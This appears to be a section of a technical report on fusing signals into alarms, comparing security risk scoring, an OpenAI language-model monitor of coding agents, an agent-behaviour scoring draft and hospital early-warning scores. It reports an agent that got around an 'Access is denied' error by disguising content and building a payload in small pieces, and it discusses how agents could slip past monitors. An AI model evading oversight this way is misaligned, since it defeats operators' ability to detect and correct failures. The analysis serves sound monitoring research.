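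Most of the false alarms were what one interviewee called *benign triggers*, where the tool correctly detects what it was built to detect but the activity is legitimate. For example, some companies knowingly keep outdated versions of Java, and a tool that looks for vulnerable versions reports every one of them. Another customer sold furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

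A vendor could count an alert triggered by harmless activity as a correct detection, while an analyst counts it as a false alarm. The same tool can therefore have a very high or very low false-alarm rate, depending on who labels the events. The same ambiguity applies to agent monitors. If a user asks an agent to delete 5,000 old files, a monitor for mass deletion correctly detects one, but the run is healthy.

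Adding more signals of the same kind doesn't solve this problem, because the same legitimate event triggers them all. The analysts relied on information from outside the logs. One team investigated a flood of unusual network traffic and learned that a colleague had installed a new security tool without telling them. Another learned to check customers' working hours after treating a quiet Friday as suspicious. For an agent, the equivalent information is the task it received and the permissions that came with it.

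The analysts valued combined evidence. One said that no single source was useful on its own, and several trusted alarms that required agreement between different systems, especially when they had written the rule themselves for the specific organisation. They had much less trust in commercial products that gave a one-line description and hid the logic. Analysts could easily distrust a composite score too if it doesn't show which signals raised it.

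Staff who distrust alarms can fail to act on a real one. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the 2013 theft of credit-card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool found the malware and raised an alarm, and a team in Bangalore passed it on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. Staff had also turned off the tool's automatic deletion of malicious files. This case would count as a success if the tool were judged only by its detection rate.

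The interviews show that an error rate for a deployed monitor means little without a rule for labelling legitimate but unusual behaviour. They can't establish how common the experiences people described are, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and relied on self-reports.

### Risk points for each user or device

*Risk-based alerting* is meant to reduce the number of alarms by accumulating weak evidence before alerting an analyst. Splunk, which sells security monitoring software, describes a system in which each detection adds a scored observation about a user or device. The analyst receives an alarm only when there are enough observations about the same user or device.

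In an example from Splunk, a suspicious command has an impact of 80 and a confidence of 70, both out of 100, which gives a risk score of 80 × 0.70 = 56. In another Splunk example, five findings on one system each have a low score but together pass the threshold. They also come from different data sources and match known attack techniques, and these extra conditions make it less likely that one cause produced all five.

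Adding points can be sound, since the Chair–Varshney rule also adds up evidence. But that rule takes its weights from measured error rates and lowers the total when a monitor does not fire. Risk scoring instead assigns points using someone's judgement of impact and confidence, and subtracts nothing when a detection does not fire. A server can therefore reach 100 points just by being busy, if it sets off fifty harmless findings worth 2 points each.

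Multiplying confidence by impact also causes a problem when several findings concern the same possible attack. Suppose five detections each indicate, with 20% confidence, that someone has stolen a particular account, and the theft would have an impact of 80. Each finding adds 16 points, so the total is 80, the same score as a confirmed theft. If one maintenance script set off all five detections, the chance of theft is still 20% and the total should be 16.

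Splunk advises operators to lower the score of events that turn out to be expected behaviour. This makes sense, but each change also alters the distribution of total scores, so an operator who wants to know the false-alarm rate has to measure it again.

#### Sums, noisy-OR and rare signals

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, compared several ways of accumulating risk on the same signals. Most of the results come from simulated logs, so they are experimental evidence and not a record of real attacks. The simulator imitates the infrastructure that Google has described in public, with 200 people, about 415,000 events a day and 26 types of attack. Canale measured the share of attacks that each method found before it exceeded ten false alarms a day:

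| Method of combining signals | Attacks found |
|---|---:|
| Sum | 2% |
| Noisy-OR | 10% |
| Noisy-OR, with less weight for rules that fire often | 49% |

*Noisy-OR* updates the risk $r$ of a user or device with each new signal of weight $w$:

$$r \leftarrow 1-(1-r)(1-w)$$

Two signals of weight 0.5 give a risk of 0.75, and the risk can never exceed 1. The rule treats each signal as an independent chance that something is wrong. It is still a sum on a logarithmic scale, because a signal of weight $w$ adds $-\ln(1-w)$ to $-\ln(1-r)$, where $r$ is the risk. It therefore double-counts repeated evidence much as a plain total does.

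The larger gain came from the weights. If a rule fires $f$ times a day and gives the signal a score of $s$, the recommended weight is

$$w = \frac{s}{1+f/10}$$

Giving less weight to signals whose rules fire often reduced false alarms from 290 to 30 a day, with each method at its own alarm threshold, while the share of attacks found stayed at 62%. Under this weighting, a signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day and 0.08 if the rule fires 90 times a day. Ten signals from the rule that fires 90 times a day, in quick succession, raise the risk only to 0.57, below the alarm level of 0.7.

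The method works without labelled attacks because almost all activity is healthy, so how often a rule fires roughly measures its false-alarm rate, the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The method has no estimate of the numerator, which is how often the rule fires during an attack. It therefore gives a common signal less weight even if that signal is the only evidence of an attack. In one test, Canale added 300 harmless new programs a day to the simulated company. New programs were then no longer rare, and fusion's detection rate for attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%.

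#### How long risk should last

Accumulated risk also has to fade, or every active user would eventually trigger an alarm. Canale halved it after a fixed period, the half-life. When the half-life increased from 1 hour to 24 hours, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day.

Suppose a user's ordinary work produces one signal of weight 0.07 every hour. With a half-life of 1 hour, the user's risk settles at about 0.13. With a half-life of 24 hours, it settles at about 0.73, above the alarm level, even though the behaviour is the same. But a short half-life also helps an attacker who waits between steps. With the 6-hour half-life that Canale used in the main tests, a risk of 0.6 falls to 0.04 after a day.

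The operator also has to know whose risk a signal should raise. Without the table that linked devices to their owners, the system treated a person's laptop and account as unrelated. Each accumulated evidence separately and could raise its own alarm, so false alarms rose by 64%. Canale also found more attacks when it let risk spread between linked people, devices and services. With at most ten false alarms a day, the share of attacks found rose from 62% to 81% for attacks that crossed several systems, but only from 63% to 66% for attacks confined to one.

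#### Limits of the simulated results

Even within the simulation, error rates from one set of worlds did not reliably hold in another. Canale set thresholds on three simulated worlds and applied them to seven new ones. False alarms averaged 8.7 to 11.0 a day, near the target of ten, but each of the better fusion methods exceeded ten in two to four of the seven worlds. New kinds of attack caused a much larger failure. One fusion method found 97% of the attack types its rules had been tuned on, but only 30% of ten types that Canale wrote later.

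Canale also tried the methods on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team of testers had simulated an intruder. Rarity-weighted fusion raised three alerts a day and found none of the 169 cases. The testers' logins looked like the millions of legitimate first-time logins to a machine. This was a hard test for fusion because there was only one kind of log. Canale describes the simulated successes as best cases, because the simulator records every system and supplies the tables that link their identities. Few companies are likely to have such complete records of their AI agents.

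### A language model as the fusion rule

OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, that reads the different kinds of evidence together (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). The model sees the whole session, including the user's messages, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it assigns a category and a severity, and it sends suspicious cases to people for review.

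In five months, the system monitored tens of millions of sessions. No real conversations received the highest severity rating, which is for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations received a moderate rating, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the traffic.

#### What the counts say about error rates

OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how many problems the monitor misses in open-ended work, and Tarre reports no false-alarm rate. The counts do limit how high that rate could be for moderate alerts. Even if every moderate alert was false and there were only 10 million sessions, these false alarms would affect 0.01% of sessions, which is below the 0.018% at which half the alarms in the running example would be genuine. This limit doesn't apply to less severe alerts, which also take up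 time if people review them.

The detection rate could be almost anything, because it depends on how many sessions were failing. If 0.02% of the 10 million sessions were failing, as in the running example, there would be 2,000 failures, and 1,000 alerts could cover at most half of them. If failures were a hundred times rarer, the monitor might have caught them all. The absence of alerts at the highest severity is just as ambiguous, because a monitor that could not recognise scheming would also have raised none.

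OpenAI's best evidence of how well the monitor detects problems is that it flagged every session employees had reported independently, and others nobody had reported. But employees report only what they notice, and problems that are obvious to a person are probably easier for a language model to notice too. If both miss the same subtle failures, comparing them can't reveal those failures. The monitor also had a perfect score in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI acknowledged that the test was easier than real deployments in several respects.

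#### What the operator gains

A language model can judge an action against what the user asked for, so it has some of the context that security analysts said their alarms lacked. For example, it can recognise that deleting 5,000 files was the task. It can also consider tool errors, wording and reasoning together without converting them to a common scale.

Reading the whole session helps detect failures that are spread over many steps. In one case OpenAI described, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and built a payload in small pieces so that no single step looked clearly wrong, before switching to an approach that complied with the rules. With a formula that adds up scores for individual steps, each of those pieces could score low and the total could stay below the threshold.

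The monitor's findings were also specific enough to act on. After that case, OpenAI changed the instructions that had encouraged the behaviour, and similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. A risk score of 0.8 alone would not have shown which instructions to change.

#### What the operator loses

The fusion rule becomes very hard to inspect when a language model combines the signals. With a weighted sum, an engineer can see how much each signal contributed and check whether two signals overlap. A language model might count "I will work around this restriction" in the agent's reasoning and the tool call that does so as two separate reasons for suspicion, even though they are largely the same evidence.

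Reasoning text could also make the monitor worse, since models often leave out what influenced them, as in the hint experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe. If an agent takes a harmful action and gives an innocent explanation, a monitor that reads both might be less likely to flag the action than one that reads only the action. An operator can measure this by running the same monitor on the same sessions with and without the reasoning, and comparing detection rates at the same false-alarm rate.

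An operator can set a threshold almost anywhere on a graded score, but with only a few severity levels can only choose which ones count as an alarm. If a threshold at one level flags 0.01% of healthy runs and a threshold at the next level down flags 2%, the operator cannot get a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The model could supply a numerical score instead, but the operator would then have to calibrate it on healthy runs.

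Any update to the monitoring model or its prompt can change how it weighs every kind of evidence, so the operator has to repeat the whole validation. The monitor and the agents may also share weaknesses if the same company trained both. In the panel experiments, even models from different companies made strongly correlated errors, so using another company's model as the monitor may not fix this. OpenAI's monitor reads sessions only after they end, so it can help staff respond to a harmful action but can't prevent it.

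### Defining normal behaviour for agents

Companies without a monitor like OpenAI's often start from a baseline of normal activity, but many find it hard to define one for agents. Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software, surveyed 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. IT Brew reports that 43.6% had difficulty defining normal agent behaviour. According to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, nearly half said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining such baselines, while about two in five said theirs were very or extremely effective.

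About 76% of respondents had baselines for user sign-ins, and roughly half had them for AI agents. The most common obstacles to wider use were false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity. Just over half said they typically needed at least four hours to investigate and resolve an anomaly of any kind. At four hours each, the 1,018 daily alarms from one signal in the running example would take more than 4,000 hours of work.

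The survey comes from a vendor whose product addresses this problem, and it records opinions, not measured performance. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. About 72% said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities, such as service accounts and agents, than from people, although fewer had baselines for non-human identities than for people. The survey is reasonable evidence that many teams lack a baseline they trust, but it can't show how well existing baselines work.

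Practitioners pointed out that an agent chooses its own steps and may use systems that the person who assigned the task never touches. One security chief described 30 seconds of AI activity on a virtual machine, where a team might see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it. A risk score that builds up over time for each user or device then has no stable identity to attach to. IT Brew quotes Patricia Titus of Abnormal AI, who says that many companies don't even have a good inventory of their agents.

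#### The AEBA draft

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for recording and scoring what agents do. It is an individually submitted Internet-Draft, a working document that expires within six months, and has not been adopted as a standard. Much of it concerns how to sign records so that an attacker can't forge or remove them.

The draft gives each event a deviation score from 0 to 1, computed as a weighted combination of four components:

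- how the current rate of events compares with the baseline;
- how far the event's category departs from what the baseline would predict;
- how likely the choice of tool is under the baseline;
- how well the event agrees with the behaviour of similar agents.

The system's builder chooses the weights and must disclose them to the teams that receive the alerts. The scoring section doesn't require anyone to measure how the components depend on each other or to check what share of high-scoring events are harmful.

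The choice of weights can reverse the ranking of two events. Suppose an invoice agent legitimately starts a new kind of work, while another agent makes a single malicious call to a tool it has never used:

| | New work | Malicious call |
|---|---:|---:|
| Event rate | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Category | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Tool choice | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Similar agents | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.60 | 0.40 |
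| Score with 70% on tool choice, 10% on each other component | 0.72 | 0.76 |

With equal weights, the harmless event ranks higher because the new work moves three components together. Kruegel and colleagues criticised this weakness in 2003. The draft also provides for separate rules that look for known attack patterns across sequences of events, and such a rule could catch the malicious call if someone had anticipated it.

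A score of 1 stands for the largest deviation seen during the baseline period, so one extreme event in that period sets the top of the scale. A later event ten times as extreme also scores 1.

To account for changing behaviour, the draft requires one baseline for recent activity, with a recommended window of 24 hours, and another for long-term activity, with a recommended window of 90 days. The system must compare each agent with both, and treat a large gap between the two baselines as a warning sign. This addresses the weakness of Shukla's rolling baseline, which gradually absorbs a failure until the failure looks normal. However, an agent on its first day of work or one that exists for only 30 seconds has no 90-day history.

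## Field evidence from hospital patient monitoring

Hospitals also combine several signals into a single score, though the signals are physiological rather than behavioural, and researchers have checked such scores against what later happened to the patients. Doctors know the normal range of each vital sign, such as heart rate or blood pressure, and what tends to change it. Serious deterioration is rare, and false alarms waste the time of the nurses who have to answer them. Hospitals record deaths, cardiac arrests and transfers to intensive care whether or not an alarm sounded, so researchers have a ground truth that doesn't depend on the monitor.

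### Separate alarms for each vital sign

A standard bedside monitor has limits for each vital sign and raises an alarm when a reading crosses one. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 were audible. That is 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. In the same month 17 patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest, one for about every 22,000 audible alarms.

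Four nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms for six types of heart rhythm disturbance and judged 88.8% of them false, which means the alarms had a precision of about 11%. The paper calls the 88.8% a false positive rate, although it is a share of alarms. One patient produced 45% of the reviewed alarms. The reviewers looked only at moments when an alarm had gone off, so their data can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

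Many correct alarms needed no response either. The reviewers confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of these episodes reached 30 seconds, the length at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Those 12 were roughly one in 300 of all alarms for this rhythm, including false ones. The other confirmed alarms resemble the benign triggers that security analysts complained about.

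Combining the signals better could have prevented some of the false alarms. The monitors recorded the heart's electrical activity through seven *leads*, each combining readings from several electrodes on the skin. The patient with the most alarms had weak signals in six leads and a clear one in the seventh, which the software could have used. In 91% of false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one lead showed a heartbeat.

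However, a majority vote among the leads would not have been a safe remedy. In one case, right-arm movement, probably from brushing teeth, produced a signal that looked like ventricular tachycardia on six of the seven leads. All six depend on the right-arm electrode, so the movement distorted them all. The one lead that doesn't use that electrode showed a normal rhythm.

The review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (2020) reports that intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working hours reacting to alarms. Staff can also stop noticing alarms. Drew and colleagues describe a death, publicised in 2010, in which a patient's monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them.

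### Adding points: the National Early Warning Score

On general wards, nurses usually measure vital signs every few hours and add up points for abnormal readings. The *National Early Warning Score* (NEWS) is the standard version in England's health service. NICE, which advises the health service on treatments and devices, lists the recommended inputs for such scores in *Visensia for early detection of deteriorating vital signs in adults in hospital* (2015): heart rate, breathing rate, systolic blood pressure, temperature, oxygen saturation and level of consciousness. Patients who need extra oxygen get additional points.

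Wong (2008), in *Optimisation of a Multi-parameter monitor for Early Warning of Patient Deterioration*, gives the points for another score of the same design, the Modified Early Warning Score:

| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (per minute) | 51–100 | 41–50 or 101–110 | under 40 or 111–129 | 130 or more |
| Breaths per minute | 9–14 | 15–20 | under 9 or 21–29 | 30 or more |
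| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 101–199 | 81–100 | 71–80 or 200 or more | under 70 |
| Temperature (°C) | 35–38.4 | – | under 35 or 38.5 or more | – |
| Consciousness | alert | reacts to voice | reacts to pain | unresponsive |

A total of 5 is critical. An alert patient with a heart rate of 112, 22 breaths a minute, a systolic pressure of 98 and a normal temperature scores 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so the nurse calls for help. Nobody would have called under one widely used set of limits on single vital signs (a heart rate above 140, more than 36 breaths a minute or a pressure below 90). Those limits would trigger a call for a patient with a heart rate of 145 and no other abnormality, whose total is only 3. The choice between the sum and the maximum of z-scores involves the same trade-off.

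Adding points resembles the optimal rule for combining signals that are independent both among patients who deteriorate and among those who don't, but vital signs are not. A single infection can cause a temperature of 38.6 °C (2 points), a heart rate of 105 (1) and 22 breaths a minute (2), which add up to a critical total of 5, even in a patient who is already recovering. The sum also ignores which readings occur together. Heart rates of 45 and 105 each score 1 point, so fast breathing gives the same total with either, although the two combinations may have quite different causes.

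Experts chose the points by judgement rather than from measured likelihood ratios. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) notes that this is also true of NEWS2, the current version of NEWS, which leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results and produces many false positives. *Manual centile-based early warning scores derived from statistical distributions* (Watkinson, Pimentel and colleagues, 2018) instead derives a score from the distribution of vital signs among hospital patients.

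Wong describes mixed results for the Modified Early Warning Score in practice. Patients with high scores were more likely to die or enter intensive care, and one hospital had fewer unexpected intensive care admissions after adopting the score, but another study found no discernible difference in outcomes. At one hospital, 2.5% of 2,607 sets of vital signs should have triggered an alarm but did not because staff had miscalculated the score. NICE's *National Early Warning Score systems that alert to deteriorating adult patients* (2020) describes five software systems that calculate NEWS automatically.

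Adding up scores for several vital signs can still work much better than a separate alarm for each. Wong cites a system that scored features of these signs, such as a change in average heart rate over three minutes, and compared the total with a threshold. In 120 hours of intensive care data, 32% of its alarms were genuine, compared with 3% for standard monitors.

### The patient status index

Lionel Tarassenko's group at Oxford developed a score that considers all the vital signs together and learns only from ordinary patients, without examples of deterioration. The group called it the *patient status index*, and it became part of a commercial product, first named BioSign and later Visensia. Wong, a member of the group, sets out how it works:

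1. Record vital signs from typical patients. The group used 3,500 hours of data from 150 patients on an acute ward.
2. Discard implausible readings.
3. Convert each vital sign to a z-score, using the average and spread in these patients.
4. Summarise about 250,000 sets of readings as 500 typical patterns, using software that groups similar sets.
5. Centre a bell curve on each pattern and average the 500 curves. This gives a probability density $p(x)$ for any combination of vital signs $x$.
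6. Compare that density with $p_{\max}$, its value when every vital sign is average:

$$\text{index}(x) = \log\frac{p_{\max}}{p(x)}$$

7. Raise an alarm if the index stays above 3 for four minutes out of five.

The index started with five vital signs, but Wong's version uses four. In data from a hospital in Pittsburgh, 48% of temperature readings were outside plausible limits, most likely because the probe had come loose and was measuring air temperature. The group dropped temperature because an unreliable signal would have made every combined score unreliable too.

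An index of 0 means that all the vital signs are average. The index reaches 3 when one vital sign is 3.0 to 3.5 standard deviations from its average and the others are normal, for example at a heart rate of 142 or 35 breaths a minute. Smaller deviations are enough if they occur together. If heart rate and breathing rate are roughly uncorrelated in the model, a heart rate of about 125 with 30 breaths a minute would raise an alarm, although neither reading would alone.

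Like any anomaly detector, the index measures how unusual a reading is, and unusual readings are not always bad. For example, the index rises slightly as oxygen saturation goes from 95% to 100%, although higher saturation is normally a good sign. Wong also found that some of the 500 patterns were outliers, which suggests that the training data included some periods of abnormal vital signs.

The model captures less of the dependence between vital signs than you would expect from its design. The bell curves in step 5 have a width of 1.49 standard deviations, which blurs the correlations because it is more than the spread of the vital signs themselves. A correlation of 0.5 in the readings would fall to roughly 0.2 in the model, so in practice the index is closer to a sum of squared z-scores. The lost information could matter, because Hugueny, Clifton and Hravnak (2010) report in *Understanding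 vital-sign abnormalities in critical care patients* that correlations between vital signs change significantly when patients become unstable.

### How well the index detected deterioration

Peter Watkinson and colleagues recorded the index during a randomised trial in Oxford, published in 2006. About 400 high-risk medical and surgical patients received either continuous electronic monitoring or usual ward care. The software calculated the index in the background but did not alert the nurses. This is a good way to measure error rates, because staff who respond to an alarm may prevent the event it predicted, which would make a correct alarm look false.

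The index was good at finding unusual vital signs but poor at predicting which patients would have a major event. NICE reports that two senior clinicians reviewed 690 changes from normal to abnormal readings and accepted 652 of them (94%) as genuine. But when the researchers compared alerts with major events (urgent calls to staff, a move to a higher level of care, cardiac arrest or death), the detection rate was 63% and the false-alarm rate was 48%, giving an alert a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. Since 56% of the monitored patients had a major event, an alert raised the probability of one from 56% to about 63%.

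A later study in a Pittsburgh step-down unit, a ward between intensive care and general care, produced better figures. With the alert threshold at 3.2, the index had a detection rate of 70.5% and a false-alarm rate of 29%. The researchers defined instability as any vital sign crossing a fixed limit, such as a heart rate above 140. A monitor that applied only those limits would have scored perfectly by definition, so these figures can't show that fusion detects more than such a monitor. The index could improve on it only by warning earlier.

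Evidence for earlier warnings comes mainly from two conference abstracts that NICE summarises. In the first, the index raised an alert an average of 15.1 hours before cardiac arrest in 14 patients, while nurses had noted instability an average of 9.3 hours before. But the study covered only the last 20 hours before the arrest and had no comparison group. At the Oxford trial's rate of about three alerts per patient per day, alerts at random times would produce an average lead of nearly 14 hours, counting from the first alert in the 20-hour window. The second abstract is more convincing because it compared 61 patients who had a cardiac arrest with 729 who did not. The index was similar in both groups 24 hours before the arrest and significantly higher in the first group from 10 hours before.

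The index raised few alerts. The systematic review *Non-Invasive Continuous Respiratory Monitoring on General Hospital Wards* (2015) gives 2.93 per patient per day in Oxford and 1.01 in Pittsburgh, while Drew and colleagues counted 187 audible alarms per bed in San Francisco. But the San Francisco patients were sicker, and their monitors tracked more signals. Part of the difference probably also arose because the index had to stay high for several minutes to trigger an alert. Drew and colleagues cite an analysis in which lengthening the alarm delay from 5 to 15 seconds could have removed 70% of alarms without combining any signals.

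Comparisons between the index and point scores have a similar problem. *Comparing Continuous with Periodic Vital Sign Scoring for Clinical Deterioration* (2023) models the index using minute-by-minute data and compares it with an early warning score that nurses calculate periodically. If the index gives earlier warnings in such a comparison, the reason could be more frequent measurements rather than how it combines them.

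### Whether patients did better

Continuous monitoring made no measurable difference to patients in the Oxford trial. Within 96 hours, 113 monitored patients (56%) and 116 control patients (58%) had a major event. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of 15 percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. It also provides little evidence about fusion, because the nurses never received the index's alerts. Software problems prevented recording for the whole monitoring period in 17% of patients.

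The Pittsburgh researchers did give staff the alerts. Hravnak, Edwards and colleagues (2008), in *Defining the Incidence of Cardiorespiratory Instability in Patients in Step-down Units*, described the first phase, in which staff could not see the index. By Wong's account, 59 of 326 patients had clinically significant deterioration and staff detected only 7 of them, so there was plenty of room for improvement. After 16 weeks of training and introduction, staff spent 8 weeks answering the alerts according to a set procedure. Hravnak, DeVita and colleagues (2011), in *Cardiorespiratory instability before and after implementing an integrated monitoring system*, compared the two 8-week periods. The main results, as NICE reports them, were:

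| | Index hidden | Staff answered alerts | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patients | 326 | 306 | |
| Serious episodes per admission | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.033 |
| Minutes of serious instability per admission | 16 | 7 | 0.050 |
| Admissions with a serious episode | 68 | 48 | 0.09 |
| Deaths | 7 | 3 | not reported |
| Unexpected deaths | 6 | 0 | not reported |

(The later analysis counted 68 admissions with serious instability in the first phase, slightly more than Wong's 59 patients.)

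Patients spent less time in a dangerous condition when staff answered the alerts, though the share who had any serious episode did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Unexpected deaths fell from six to zero. If the risk had stayed the same, a split this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. But the researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random, and the hospital trained its nurses and doctors between the two periods. NICE warns that this training and other changes in care could explain the improvement.

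Studies of emergency teams, which wards call when a patient deteriorates, show why study design matters. Wong cites one evaluation that reported a 65% reduction in cardiac arrests with such a team, while a randomised trial called MERIT found no improvement in outcomes. The MERIT investigators noted that even hospitals with a team did not adequately monitor patients or respond to changes in vital signs. A better detector can't help much if those problems remain. For example, if an index detects 70% of deteriorating patients, staff respond correctly to three-quarters of those alerts, and treatment prevents harm in half of those cases, only about 26% of deteriorating patients benefit. Some of them would have received the same treatment without the index.

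Later studies of continuous monitoring have also had mixed results. The 2015 review lists a study of 5,959 patients in which transfers to intensive care fell from 2.1% to 1.1%, and another of 3,747 patients in which they barely changed (2.7% and 2.6%). In *Enhancing discharge decision-making through continuous monitoring in an acute admission ward* (2024), researchers randomly assigned 400 patients to usual care with or without a wearable sensor. The share who went home safely was 33.2% with the sensor and 30.8% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain, and the researchers stopped the trial early because it was unlikely to show a benefit. The trial tested whether more data improved doctors' discharge decisions, so it is only indirect evidence about alarms.

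### How far the comparison reaches

Human physiology gives hospital monitors a stable baseline that agent monitors lack. When Wong compared the Oxford patients with those in Pittsburgh, the average of each vital sign differed by at most 0.22 standard deviations. An index trained in one country could therefore work in another with nearly the same threshold. Dubey's agent monitor needed a new baseline even when only the language model changed. An agent's normal behaviour can also change with each new task or tool.

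Unlike patients, agents might adapt to the alarm threshold. If developers train an agent using a monitor's scores, the training can favour misconduct that the monitor rates as harmless. The monitor's detection rate would then fall, while its false-alarm rate, which is easier to check, would stay the same.

Deterioration is also much more common in these hospital studies than failure is in the running example. More than half of the Oxford patients had a major event, while 0.02% of agent runs fail. At the Pittsburgh error rates, a monitor in the agent service would catch 14 of the day's 20 failing runs and raise about 29,000 false alarms.

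Agent operators can run large randomised trials more quickly than hospitals can. Suppose the service sends alarms to staff for only a random half of its runs, to test whether alarms halve the number of harmful failures. If every failure causes harm when staff receive no alarm, the trial needs about 470,000 runs, or about five days of traffic, for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. But someone would have to find the roughly 70 harmful failures among those runs without relying on the monitor being tested. Hospitals can count deaths and transfers from their ordinary records, but an agent operator may never learn that an invoice total was wrong.
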